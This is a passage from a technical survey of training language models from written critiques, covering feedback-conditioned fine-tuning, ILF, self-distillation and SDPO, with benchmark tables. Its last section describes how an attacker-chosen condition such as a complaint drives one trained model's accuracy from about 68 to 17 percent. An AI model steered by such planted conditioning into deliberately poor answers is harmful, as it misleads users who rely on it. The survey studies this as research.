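Step 4 again uses hindsight relabelling. When the model writes a wrong answer after being given "correct and clear", training pairs that answer with a critique saying it is wrong. At test time, the software draws praise from the same pool and puts it before each question.

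### The benchmark results

The table shows accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. AIME is a US competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 13.3 | 3.3 | 69.2 | 32.4 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
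| FCP, offline only | 7.5 | 3.3 | 68.7 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 13.3 | 75.7 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 25.8 | 9.2 | 75.1 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 37.1 |
| FCP with online rounds | 25.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 38.7 |

With online rounds, the FCP did about as well as GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead means little, since one AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points. The two methods also did best on different tests.

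On three benchmarks of general reasoning, the base model averaged 38.7 percent, the offline FCP 43.5 and rejection sampling 44.6. Online rounds raised the FCP to 47.8. The best scalar method reached 47.5 by combining rejection sampling with GRPO, which scored 43.9 alone. Results were also close on IFEval, an instruction-following test that neither training set targeted. The FCP scored 39.0 percent and GRPO 38.5, up from 36.8 before training.

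GRPO might have done better on mathematics with a different reward. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's scores from 0 to 10, which also depend on qualities such as clarity. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, because both methods learn from the same critic. But mathematics answers are easy to check automatically, and many trainers would reward correct answers instead. The result shows that the critic's words can be as useful as its scores, but not that they are as useful as checking the answers directly.

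### Why the second stage matters

On mathematics, the offline stage added 1.8 points and the online rounds added another 9.9. Conditioning on a fixed set of critiques was slightly worse than rejection sampling, which discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest. On general reasoning, the offline stage contributed more, 4.8 of the 9.1 points gained, but rejection sampling again did slightly better. So at this scale there is no sign that the bad answers and their critiques made a fixed dataset more useful.

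The small gain on mathematics is consistent with the theory, which assumes that the model generalises perfectly to new problems. If the critic reliably recognises correct answers, a model that has learned the conditional distribution exactly should solve every problem that the reference model ever solves, because the condition includes "correct". The actual model still got most problems wrong because it has to choose its first steps before anyone knows whether they will lead to the right answer, and two examples per problem don't teach it to do this for new problems.

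Online rounds help by supplying new answers that reflect the model's current mistakes and by concentrating on the target feedback, which is the condition that matters at test time. The amount of data probably isn't the main reason they help. Accuracy peaked within 30 rounds, or about 246,000 answers, while the offline stage may have used up to 500,000, depending on how many problems the filter removed.

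The online update is also close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose that the target feedback is a single sentence $c^+$ and that every answer receives exactly this sentence from the critic. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c^+)}\big[\nabla \log \pi(o \mid x, c^+)\big] = \sum_o \nabla \pi(o \mid x, c^+) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The model learns nothing, on average, from answers that all turn out as requested. It learns when some answers get a different critique and train under that critique instead. The answers that did draw the praise then make up the whole update under $c^+$, which is the case in which Russo's result gives the same direction as REINFORCE. We should therefore expect the online rounds to improve the model at roughly the rate of a reinforcement learning method with the same critic, and they did.

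This leaves open whether the critiques contribute anything beyond "correct" and "incorrect". Two further runs would help answer that. One would repeat both stages with each critique reduced to one of those two words. The other would run rejection sampling in online rounds, training each time on the correct answers only. Luo and colleagues ran rejection sampling only on fixed data, so their FCP is the only supervised method in the comparison that was trained on newly generated answers.

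### Does the method do without scores?

Luo and colleagues write that the FCP works without verifiers, conversion to scalars or filtering of the data. This is true only of the loss, which contains no reward and gives praised answers no more weight than criticised ones. The experiment as a whole used correctness to choose the offline training pairs, the critic's scores to build the pool of target feedback, and the reference answers to inform the critic.

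The scores would be the easiest to replace, because the pool only has to contain praise, and a person could pick out or write a few dozen suitable sentences in an hour. Removing the correctness check would be a bigger change, since the check guarantees that half of the offline examples are right, even on problems that the base model usually gets wrong. But the online rounds train on whatever the model writes, correct or not, and most of the gain on mathematics came from them.

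The reference answers are the hardest to do without. Luo and colleagues recommend verbal feedback especially for tasks where no program can check the result, but the critic in their experiments always had reference answers, which a critic of legal advice or fiction would not have. A better test of the claim would be to hide the reference answers from the critic, GPT-5-nano, take two random answers to each problem and write the target feedback by hand.

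### Casual remarks, expert reviews and the update schedule

Luo and colleagues varied several settings of the online stage. Their default was 512 problems per round and a single update. The table shows the average on the mathematics benchmarks.

| Setting | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 35.3 | – |
| Casual remarks instead of expert reviews | 32.8 | −2.5 |
| 2,048 problems and four updates per round | 38.7 | +3.4 |
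| Batches of 256 | 37.7 | +2.4 |
| A loss that corrects for answer length | 36.0 | +0.7 |
| Different target feedback for each of the four answers | 34.1 | −1.2 |
| Online problems from another dataset | 34.3 | −1.0 |

The update schedule made the largest difference. The headline result of 38.7 comes from the version with four updates, and the default version would have scored 3.1 points below GRPO. Luo and colleagues don't report similar variants of GRPO, so it may also have had room to improve. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

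Conditioning on casual remarks, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow", still raised accuracy by 5.8 points over the base model. Luo and colleagues see this as a good sign for learning from real users, whose comments are plentiful and easy to collect. But GPT-5-nano wrote these remarks too, with the correct answer in its prompt, although it was instructed to react only to the model's answer. A real user who asks for help with a problem often can't tell whether the solution is right. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates vague and informal wording, but gives little evidence of how well it would tolerate mistaken users.

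### When praise for brevity shortens every answer

Some target feedback made the online rounds unstable. When the pool included praise for being concise, the model's answers became steadily shorter and the training loss fluctuated. After Luo and colleagues removed the conditions about length, answers grew steadily longer, as they did with GRPO.

Repeated reweighting explains why answers keep getting shorter. Suppose a model writes answers of 300, 500 and 700 tokens equally often, and the critic calls them concise with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average length starts at 500 tokens and falls to 420 after one perfect round of conditioning on "concise" and to 344 after three. In theory the decline stops at the shortest answers the reference model writes, but a real network can generalise from "shorter is more concise" and write even shorter ones.

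Shorter answers are more of a concern in mathematics than in most writing, because the text includes the model's working, and a model that writes less also does less of the calculation on the page. The critic would mark a wrong answer as wrong however short it was, which should work against the trend towards shorter answers. This evidently didn't keep the length stable, though Luo and colleagues don't report how accuracy changed in the run where answers shrank.

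The problem may have started with the critic's instructions. The prompt gives three examples of a reviewer's summary, and all three mention length, describing answers as "too long and complicated", "too verbose" and "concise and clear". GPT-5-nano then wrote many critiques about length, and praise for concision entered the pool, where someone had to notice it and filter it out. Any other quality that the critic habitually mentions could be amplified in the same way, and most are harder to monitor than length. For example, a simple graph would not show that answers were sounding more and more confident.

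### Successors in 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. The September 2026 survey by Tayal and colleagues discusses both methods but cites no replication. Several papers have built on the idea, though.

The largest experiments are in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which applied feedback conditioning to existing documents instead of a model's own outputs. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated each document on five qualities, such as expertise and factual accuracy, and wrote a short critique. A 7.5-billion-parameter model then trained on the documents, each preceded by either its critique or a simple label from "low" to "high". At test time, the prompt began with a description of high-quality text. Qwen critiqued each document once, before training, so there were no online rounds.

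This work compares labels with critiques, which the FCP experiments did not do. Across eight benchmarks, the average score was 53.1 percent with labels and 55.7 percent with critiques. Cui and colleagues conclude that free-form critiques are better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the difference comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where critiques scored 59.5 percent and labels 41.2 percent. On the other seven benchmarks, critiques led by an average of only 0.4 points, and on the harder MATH benchmark they did worse than both labels and ordinary training.

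The test prompts may account for the rest. Cui and colleagues also gave their baseline, trained on the plain documents, the same choice of opening text as the model they compared it with. The baseline scored 46.8 percent with the labels available and 49.6 with the critiques. Training with labels added 6.3 points to the corresponding baseline score, and training with critiques added 6.1. Critiques made better prompts, even for a model that had not been trained on them, but training on them was no more effective than training on labels.

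Cui and colleagues also found that the critic's criteria matter. In a coding experiment, critiques raised accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark from 35.7 to 45.9 percent but lowered it on the MBPP benchmark from 49.6 to 47.5 percent. They attribute the drop to their rating scheme, which assesses writing style and educational value but not whether a program works. When they used labels in supervised fine-tuning, gains were 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets, much smaller than in earlier stages of training. As with SteerLM's scores in *HelpSteer2*, conditioning on quality seems to help less when the data are already good.

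*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses a different weakness: methods of this kind tend to reproduce the average quality of the examples they select, much as conditioning on praise produces a typical praised answer. The paper states the goal in natural language as exceeding a quality threshold, so that the model learns to produce outputs above that threshold rather than match it. It reports better results than standard offline methods on avoiding toxic text, writing code and making recommendations.

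Other researchers have questioned whether a critique should be a goal. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts the FCP and its predecessors, which treat feedback as something for the output to match, with methods that treat it as information about whether an attempt succeeded. In the latter, the critique guides a revision, and the model can then train on the corrected answer.

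## Training the model to do without the critique

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy needs praise in front of every request. Other methods use critiques only during training, so that the model learns to answer better from the request alone. They are judged by first-attempt accuracy, the accuracy of the model's first answer with no critique available.

One approach is to let the model answer, show it a critique, let it revise, and reward both answers. Song and colleagues tried this with GRPO on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The revisions improved, but the first answers were right 35.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for a model trained with GRPO on single answers without critiques.

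Much of this training changes how the model responds to a failed answer and its critique, but a new request contains neither. The reward also does little to improve the first answer. Song and colleagues by default stop the exchange as soon as an answer is right. If the total reward is the sum over the two turns, a right first answer then earns 1, the same as a wrong answer followed by a right revision. When the critiques are so good that revisions nearly always succeed, the total is nearly the same whether or not the first answer was right.

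### Keeping the revision and dropping the critique

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) avoids this problem by leaving the critique out of the final training data. Scheurer and colleagues first tried it on summaries in 2022, and *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) extended it to code. The model attempts a set of programming tasks, and unit tests identify the programs that fail. A person picks a failed program and writes what is wrong with it and how to fix it. A second model, the reviser, takes the task, the program and the critique and writes revisions. The original model then trains on tasks paired with revisions that pass the tests. In the `flatten` example, it would train on the request followed by the good function, without the poor function or the complaint.

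Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks for beginners. The model failed all 30 attempts at each of 321 tasks. The reviser was a copy of the model, fine-tuned on human critiques and corrections for 44 of these tasks. On another 128, 19 percent of its revisions passed the tests, and 61 percent of the tasks got at least one revision that passed, which left 78 programs for the final training. The table shows results on 100 separate tasks: how often a single program passed all the tests (pass@1) and how often at least one of ten did (pass@10).

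| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Critiques and revisions by InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |
| Revisions by people | 33% | 68% |
| Human critiques, revisions by the reviser (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

ILF raised the model's pass@1 from 26 percent before fine-tuning to 36 percent. Chen and colleagues' headline result, a rise from 22 to 36 percent, compares ILF with training on MBPP's own solutions. ILF also scored 3 points higher than training on human-written revisions, but with 100 test tasks, that difference may be chance.

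The official solutions may have done badly because they were unlike what the model would write. Chen and colleagues found that MBPP's solutions included more programs that the model considered very improbable than the revisions did. A revision keeps most of the model's program and changes the part that fails, so learning it requires a smaller change to the weights.

Summaries have no unit tests, so Chen and colleagues used a language model as a judge. They generated five revisions for each critique and trained on the one that the judge rated as incorporating the critique best. The trained model's summaries improved as the number of critiques grew, up to 5,000, and training on revisions worked at least as well as training on summaries that people wrote from scratch.

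ILF is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a better source of samples. Plain rejection sampling would have yielded no training examples from the 128 tasks, since 30 attempts at each produced no correct program. With critiques, about one revision in five passed. Critiques therefore make it possible to train on answers that the reference model almost never writes unaided, which conditioning on praise can do only if such answers are already in the data.

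The method discards the revisions that fail, though, and in this experiment it depended on human annotators, who took an average of 27 minutes per program, including the time to correct it themselves. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote the critiques and revisions instead, the gain disappeared. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as models improved, and most of the later work uses critiques written by models.

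### Scoring a revision as if it were a first answer

Song and colleagues' self-distillation replaces ILF's filter with reinforcement learning. Training on one request takes four steps:

1. The model writes a first answer $y_0$ to the request $x_0$, and the answer gets a reward.
2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, writes a critique of it.
3. The software joins the request, the first answer and the critique into a longer prompt $x_1$. The model reads this and writes a revision $y_1$, which gets its own reward.
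4. Training changes the probability of $y_1$ given $x_0$ alone, as if the model had written the revision at the first attempt.

The update in the last step has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\big[\, w(y_1)\, A(y_1)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0) \,\big]$$

where $A$ is the revision's reward minus a baseline, and $w$ is a weight that corrects for the revision having come from the longer prompt. The method's success depended on both choices.

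GRPO's usual baseline would be the average reward of the revisions in the group. Suppose the model writes eight first answers to a puzzle, two of them right, and then eight revisions. The table shows $A$ for a right and a wrong revision, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Revisions that are right | Baseline from the revisions: right / wrong | Baseline from the first answers: right / wrong |
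|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0 / – | 0.75 / – |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| 0 of 8 | – / 0 | – / −0.25 |

In the first row, the model solves the puzzle every time after a critique and only a quarter of the time without one, so it still has much to learn. But the usual baseline is 1, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. This would happen often. If each revision succeeds 95 percent of the time, all eight succeed in 66 percent of groups, and at 99 percent they do so in 92 percent of groups, so better critiques would produce less training.

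Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers, which is 0.25 here. Correct revisions then keep a positive advantage until the model gets the puzzle right unaided.

The weight $w$ is the probability of the revision without the critique divided by its probability with the critique:

$$w(y_1) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)}$$

With this weight, the average update is exactly the gradient of first-attempt reward, but in practice the weight causes two problems. First, it shrinks the update most where the critique helped most. If the model gives `if` a probability of 0.95 after the complaint about nesting and 0.2 without it, that token multiplies the weight by 0.21. Second, these factors multiply over the whole answer. If every token in a 200-token revision is 5 percent less probable without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004. Since the weights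 average 1, a few rare revisions must have enormous weights, and those revisions would dominate the training.

Song and colleagues tried two ways of clipping the weights, but training stayed unstable. They got the best results by setting $w$ to 1, which drops the correction and makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient. In the first row of the table, the update amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the revisions, multiplied by 0.75. This method is close to ILF, except that requests the model already answers well count for less, and training makes failed revisions less likely instead of ignoring them. Plain rejection sampling on the correct revisions did worse in their tests.

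*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) accepts a similar bias. Its method keeps the start of a failed answer, rewrites the rest using the critique, and trains the student only on the rewritten part, without showing it the critique.

### Predicting the critique as an extra task

Song and colleagues' second method adds a supervised loss to two-turn reinforcement learning. After each answer, the model also trains to predict the critique of it:

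$$L_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_{h} \log \pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)$$

where $h$ counts the turns. The loss treats the answers as fixed, so it trains the model only to write the critique. Its effect on the answers has to come through the weights that both tasks share.

Song and colleagues analyse this in a simplified setting, where the model's outputs come from a fixed distribution and training has just begun. When successes are rare, the reward gives a noisy signal. The successes can also provide similar information, in which case they change the model's internal representation of the problem in only a few directions. Critiques of failed answers can provide information about the other directions. A model that learns to predict "you assumed that both speakers were knights" has to represent that assumption somewhere, and the same representation could help it avoid the mistake.

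The table gives first-attempt accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models in the last two rows trained on different sets of mathematics problems, DAPO and DeepMath.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
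| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

On two of the three puzzles, self-distillation and critique prediction were both more than twice as accurate as either version of GRPO. The gains on MATH500 were much smaller, 2 to 8 points over one-turn GRPO. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems, as they do in the puzzles. On story writing, which a language model scored from 1 to 10, one-turn GRPO got 6.83, self-distillation 8.80 and critique prediction 8.40.

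The critic was almost 30 times the size of the model being trained, and one-turn GRPO trained without its critiques. Some of self-distillation's advantage over one-turn GRPO may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems, passed on through the critiques. Two-turn GRPO included critiques before each revision, so access to them can't explain the advantage over that version. Song and colleagues also tested whether the text of the critiques mattered, by replacing each one with "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect". Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, a result that favours written critiques. Luo and colleagues' experiments lacked this comparison. However, it doesn't show whether the critiques helped by explaining errors or by revealing part of the solution.

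On Binary Matrix, two-turn GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0 percent without either method, while training on single answers reached only 12.5 percent. This is probably because the untrained model solved about one puzzle in a thousand, so one-turn training had almost no successes to reinforce. Critiques would produce some successes on the second turn, and the skill could carry over to the first if both turns require the same procedure. *Progress-SQL* (2026) reports a similar result for models that turn questions into database queries. Models trained with up to four turns of diagnostic feedback wrote more accurate queries than those trained with one, even though they were tested on a single attempt without feedback. Training on revisions can therefore improve first answers, but the results on the other two puzzles show that it doesn't always do so.

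### Why critique fine-tuning needs detailed critiques

*Critique Fine-Tuning* trains a model only to predict critiques, without a reward or training on answers. In the main experiment, GPT-4o critiqued 50,000 existing solutions, about 56 percent of which it judged correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.8 percent on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 57.1 percent after training to write these critiques. When trained on GPT-4o's own solutions instead, it averaged 50.4 percent.

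When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average fell to 52.0 percent, only slightly better than imitating GPT-4o's solutions. Training a different model on Luo and colleagues' brief comments lowered its average to 9.1 percent, about a third of its starting value.

Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the coarseness of the critiques. That could explain why the model failed to improve, but not why its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 63.8 to 27.0 percent. Fine-tuning probably made the model less likely to write out solutions, because every example trained it to produce a line or two of assessment instead of solving the problem. GPT-4o's critiques would do less damage because a detailed critique works through the problem and often reaches the right answer, so learning to write one still involves learning to solve problems.

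This would also explain why critique prediction is safer in Song and colleagues' method. Reinforcement learning continues to train the answers, so a model that started to write reviews instead of solutions would lose reward. When their model has time for more than one attempt, it can also critique its first answer and revise it. Accuracy rose over the first few rounds of self-critique and then levelled off.

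### Comparing predictions token by token

Song and colleagues' self-distillation needs a complete revision. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues instead go back over the answer that the model has already written. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), computes the probability of each token in that answer twice, once from the request alone and once with feedback in the prompt. The model plays the student in the first case and the teacher in the second. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

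$$L = \sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. The teacher's side counts as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

At the fork in the poor `flatten` function, the student gives `out` a probability of 0.8 and `if` a probability of 0.2. Suppose the teacher, which has the complaint about nesting in its prompt, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which is −2.08 for `out` and +1.50 for `if`. The advantage is close to zero at `def`, where the teacher and student agree. GRPO would give every token in the function the same negative advantage.

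The same complaint makes `out` more likely in feedback-conditioned fine-tuning but less likely in SDPO, because SDPO's prompt presents the complaint as feedback on a failed earlier attempt and asks for a correct solution.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. It adds little computing time, because computing probabilities for an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one. With SDPO, the model can also start learning before its first success. On programming problems so hard that 64 attempts produced a solution less than 3 percent of the time, training with SDPO on the single problem being solved found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

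These results only partly reflect learning from critiques. If any attempt in the group solves the problem, the teacher's prompt contains that solution and omits the error messages. The teacher relies on the feedback only when every attempt fails. A second experiment, on four sciences and the use of software tools, used successful attempts and no written feedback. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent over two models and GRPO averaged 66.6. Nearly all of that lead came from chemistry, where one of the models scored 80.0 percent with SDPO and 56.7 with GRPO. On the other four subjects, the two methods were 0.4 points apart.

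The simplest form of training was also unstable because the student and teacher share weights, so each update changes the teacher too. Hübotter and colleagues made it more stable by using a teacher whose weights follow the student's slowly or stay close to the original model's, and by replacing the KL divergence with a symmetric measure.

### A teacher with information the student lacks

SDPO assumes that the student can learn to do everything the teacher does better, without being given the feedback. Several papers from the second half of 2026 dispute this. Most study teachers that are given a worked solution, which is stronger help than a critique, but the argument applies to any text that the student will not have.

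*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the extra text helps the teacher. Starting from the beginnings of failed solutions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered the right answer 77 percent of the time with the reference solution in its prompt and 37 percent without it. An unrelated solution gave 32 percent, so the content of the solution made the difference. The student never sees that content. If $r$ is the hidden text and $z$ is everything the student can see, then the best the student can do with the forward KL divergence is to match the teacher's average:

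$$\pi^*(a \mid z) = \sum_r P(r \mid z)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid z, r)$$

Suppose that half of the critiques of `flatten` functions say "use recursion" and half say "avoid recursion", depending on the reader's taste, and that the request doesn't indicate which the reader prefers. The teacher writes the recursive version with probability 0.99 given the first critique and 0.01 given the second. The student learns to write it half the time, however long it trains. The reverse KL divergence, which SDPO uses in its basic form, leads to a different kind of average but can't supply the missing information either.

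*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a student learns nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. The task is to write a string of digits that are either all 0 or all 1. A student that picks each digit at random succeeds at ten digits about once in 500 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and writes it in every position, so it always succeeds. But that last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever digits the student wrote before it. Averaged over attempts, the teacher therefore predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability at every position, as the student already does. The student could solve the task by repeating its own first digit, but the teacher's predictions don't favor doing so.

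Students can also pick up behaviour that makes sense only for the teacher. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students in a mathematics test wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when the prompt contained only the question. *DOPD* (2026) reports that when only the teacher or only the student had the extra information, training went slightly better than usual at first, but performance later declined and the outputs lost their variety.

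*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) lists the averaging problem as one explanation for such failures and cites another from earlier work. A teacher that has seen a solution tends not to express doubt, so the student learns to stop expressing it. Expressing doubt helps a student that has to find the answer itself, because a remark such as "let me check this" often comes just before the model corrects a mistake.

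*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the field, proposes a rule for choosing what the teacher sees. Information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will have at test time, and harmful if the student would have to memorise or presuppose it. By this rule, "removes only one layer of nesting" is a good critique because anyone who reads the request and the code can find the fault. "The hidden test uses an empty list" is a worse one, although the lesson to handle empty lists would be fine.

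### Copying the critic's style

Training on a critique that passes this test can still give the model unwanted habits. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) shows this in an image generator, where the effect is easy to see. When an image misses part of a request, a critic rewrites the prompt, and the model (as student) trains to draw from the original prompt what it would draw (as teacher) from the rewritten one. The researchers biased one critic toward sunsets. The share of the student's images with a sunset rose from 2.2 percent to over 80 percent, while the images matched their prompts little better than before, or worse. In a variant that also updated the teacher from the student after each round, the share approached 100 percent within two rounds.

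The token-by-token signal has the same weakness in text. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* shows that when a small model solves a problem correctly but the teacher's prompt contains a differently written reference solution, the teacher lowers the probability of tokens throughout the correct answer because they don't resemble the reference. When the answer does contain an error, the penalty there is hard to distinguish from the penalties on sound reasoning.

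Some of the signal may not depend on the solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) found in its mathematics experiments that much of the signal came from the wording of the teacher's prompt, whether the solution in the prompt was right or wrong. The wrong solutions were probably close to correct, and the paper measured the signal before training began, so a solution's content could matter more in other conditions. Anyone who reports a gain from critiques should also train with an irrelevant critique in the same prompt to see how much of the gain remains.

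### Repairs

Most proposed remedies are designed to make the teacher and student differ only where the answer is wrong. Gensyn's researchers use step-aligned feedback, in which the critic repeats each correct step of the student's solution almost word for word and rewrites only the incorrect steps, in the student's style. The teacher's predictions then match the student's up to the error and differ sharply there. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter critic, average accuracy was 5 points higher than with reference solutions and 16 points higher than with GRPO.

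That experiment had 282 training problems and 30 test problems, so 5 points correspond to one and a half test problems. The feedback also takes more work to produce, because a capable critic has to respond to every new answer, while a reference solution can be reused throughout training. And it can't help when the student's approach is wrong from the start, because there are no correct steps to repeat. The critic then writes out its own solution, which brings back the original difficulty.

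A critique may help without rewriting anything. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares teachers that see a reference solution with teachers that see a critique, written by a critic with access to the same solution. After an error, only the critique raised the probability of words that begin a self-correction. Each critique quoted the faulty passage and explained why it was wrong. The quotation showed the teacher where the error was, and the explanation made the teacher lower the probability of continuing with it. Without the explanation, this second effect shrank, and with an 8-billion-parameter teacher it reversed. This suggests that a critique can avoid the loss of useful doubt, because it teaches the student to notice an error and turn back, whereas a finished solution contains no errors to notice.

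For the image generator, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses a matched template so that only the correction from the critic's rewrite enters the teacher's signal. This improved the benchmark score with almost no takeover by sunsets. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) instead changes how the feedback is worded. Its prompt tells the critic to write instructions that make sense from the task alone, without the student's attempt or the reference answer. This should prevent remarks about "the given solution", and it moves the critique closer to something the student could have worked out.

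Another group of remedies checks the feedback against the environment. *AdviSD* (2026) trains a model that advises a stronger one over many steps. The teacher's prompt combines written reflections with evidence from running the advice, the relevant checks and the final score. When no workable teacher prompt exists, the method omits the self-distillation loss and continues training on the reward with GRPO. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the use of such evidence. It compares 16 kinds of teacher information on three tests for agents and finds that observations from the environment, strategies that take account of mistakes, and detailed reference attempts often helped, while a correct solution was not enough. Models that write long chains of reasoning benefited less consistently. The paper also proposes screening information before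 training by measuring whether it changes the student's predictions more at known mistakes than elsewhere. The teacher's accuracy was an unreliable guide, because a teacher can do well by using leaked information that the student will never have.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines self-distillation with feedback prediction, similar to combining Song and colleagues' two methods. Its agent learns from tool outputs and the results of running code, without rewards or an outside teacher. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to simulated social behaviour, where no program can check the answer and the feedback is noisy and subjective. Its teacher reads a judge's reflection instead of the raw feedback, and GRPO trains the model on the first answers and the revisions as one group.

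*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) uses no teacher. It trains the model by supervised fine-tuning on explanations of the model's own attempts and leaves the actions out of the loss. The model therefore doesn't have to average over information that only a teacher would see, and it has no rewritten answer to copy. The paper reports that agents still act better after this training. However, the method is close to critique fine-tuning and may also depend on detailed text. The model can learn from an explanation of why a database update failed, but "the approach was flawed" would leave it like Luo and colleagues' model, which was trained to write assessments and got worse at mathematics.

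## What happens when the condition is missing or reversed

A model trained with feedback-conditioned fine-tuning can still write poor answers. Training makes each criticised output more likely after its critique, but the loss does not make that output less likely in general. The trained model's answers therefore depend on the text before the request. A user may omit that text, a developer may change it, and an attacker may choose it.

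### Asking for a bad answer

Luo and colleagues tested their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) on the MATH500 benchmark with four critiques as the condition. One was praise, "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion." Another was a complaint, "Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused. Unclear and disorganized." They also gave the critiques to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, in a sentence stating the critique its answer was expected to receive.

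| Condition | FCP accuracy (%) | Instruct model accuracy (%) | FCP answer length (tokens) | FCP answers with code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 68.5 | 76.2 | 605 | 22.7 |
| Complaint | 17.1 | 77.4 | 1,442 | 55.6 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 77.5 | 722 | 46.3 |
| Correct but with superfluous code | 53.9 | 76.6 | 659 | 74.3 |

The base model scored 63.8 percent with no condition, so the score was 4.7 points higher under praise and 46.7 points lower under the complaint. The model tested under these two conditions was probably the FCP before its online rounds, since its score under praise almost matches that version's benchmark result. The larger effect of the complaint is not surprising. Since one mistake is enough to spoil a solution, a model can learn to fail more easily than to succeed.

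The complaint does not mention the final answer. Presumably most of the answers that the critic called incoherent were also wrong, and the model learned to produce both faults together. The last two rows show a similar problem. Both critiques call the answer correct, so if the model could treat each remark separately, it should have been about as accurate as it was under praise. Instead it did no better than the base model, and it lost almost 15 points when the critique mentioned superfluous code. This is some evidence against the idea that a model will learn "correct" and "easy to read" as independent instructions that it can combine freely.

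The instruct model's accuracy hardly changed, and none of its answers contained code. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model being trained only on verified good examples. But the model had never learned what such critiques mean, and the sentence only predicted criticism without telling it to answer badly. It might well give wrong answers if asked for them directly.

Luo and colleagues regard the FCP's sensitivity to its feedback condition as a useful form of control. Training on bad examples did not stop the model from answering well when conditioned on praise, and the model can also follow requests about style. Deliberately bad answers can be useful too, since a teacher could ask for flawed proofs for students to correct, and a researcher could generate mistakes to train a critic.

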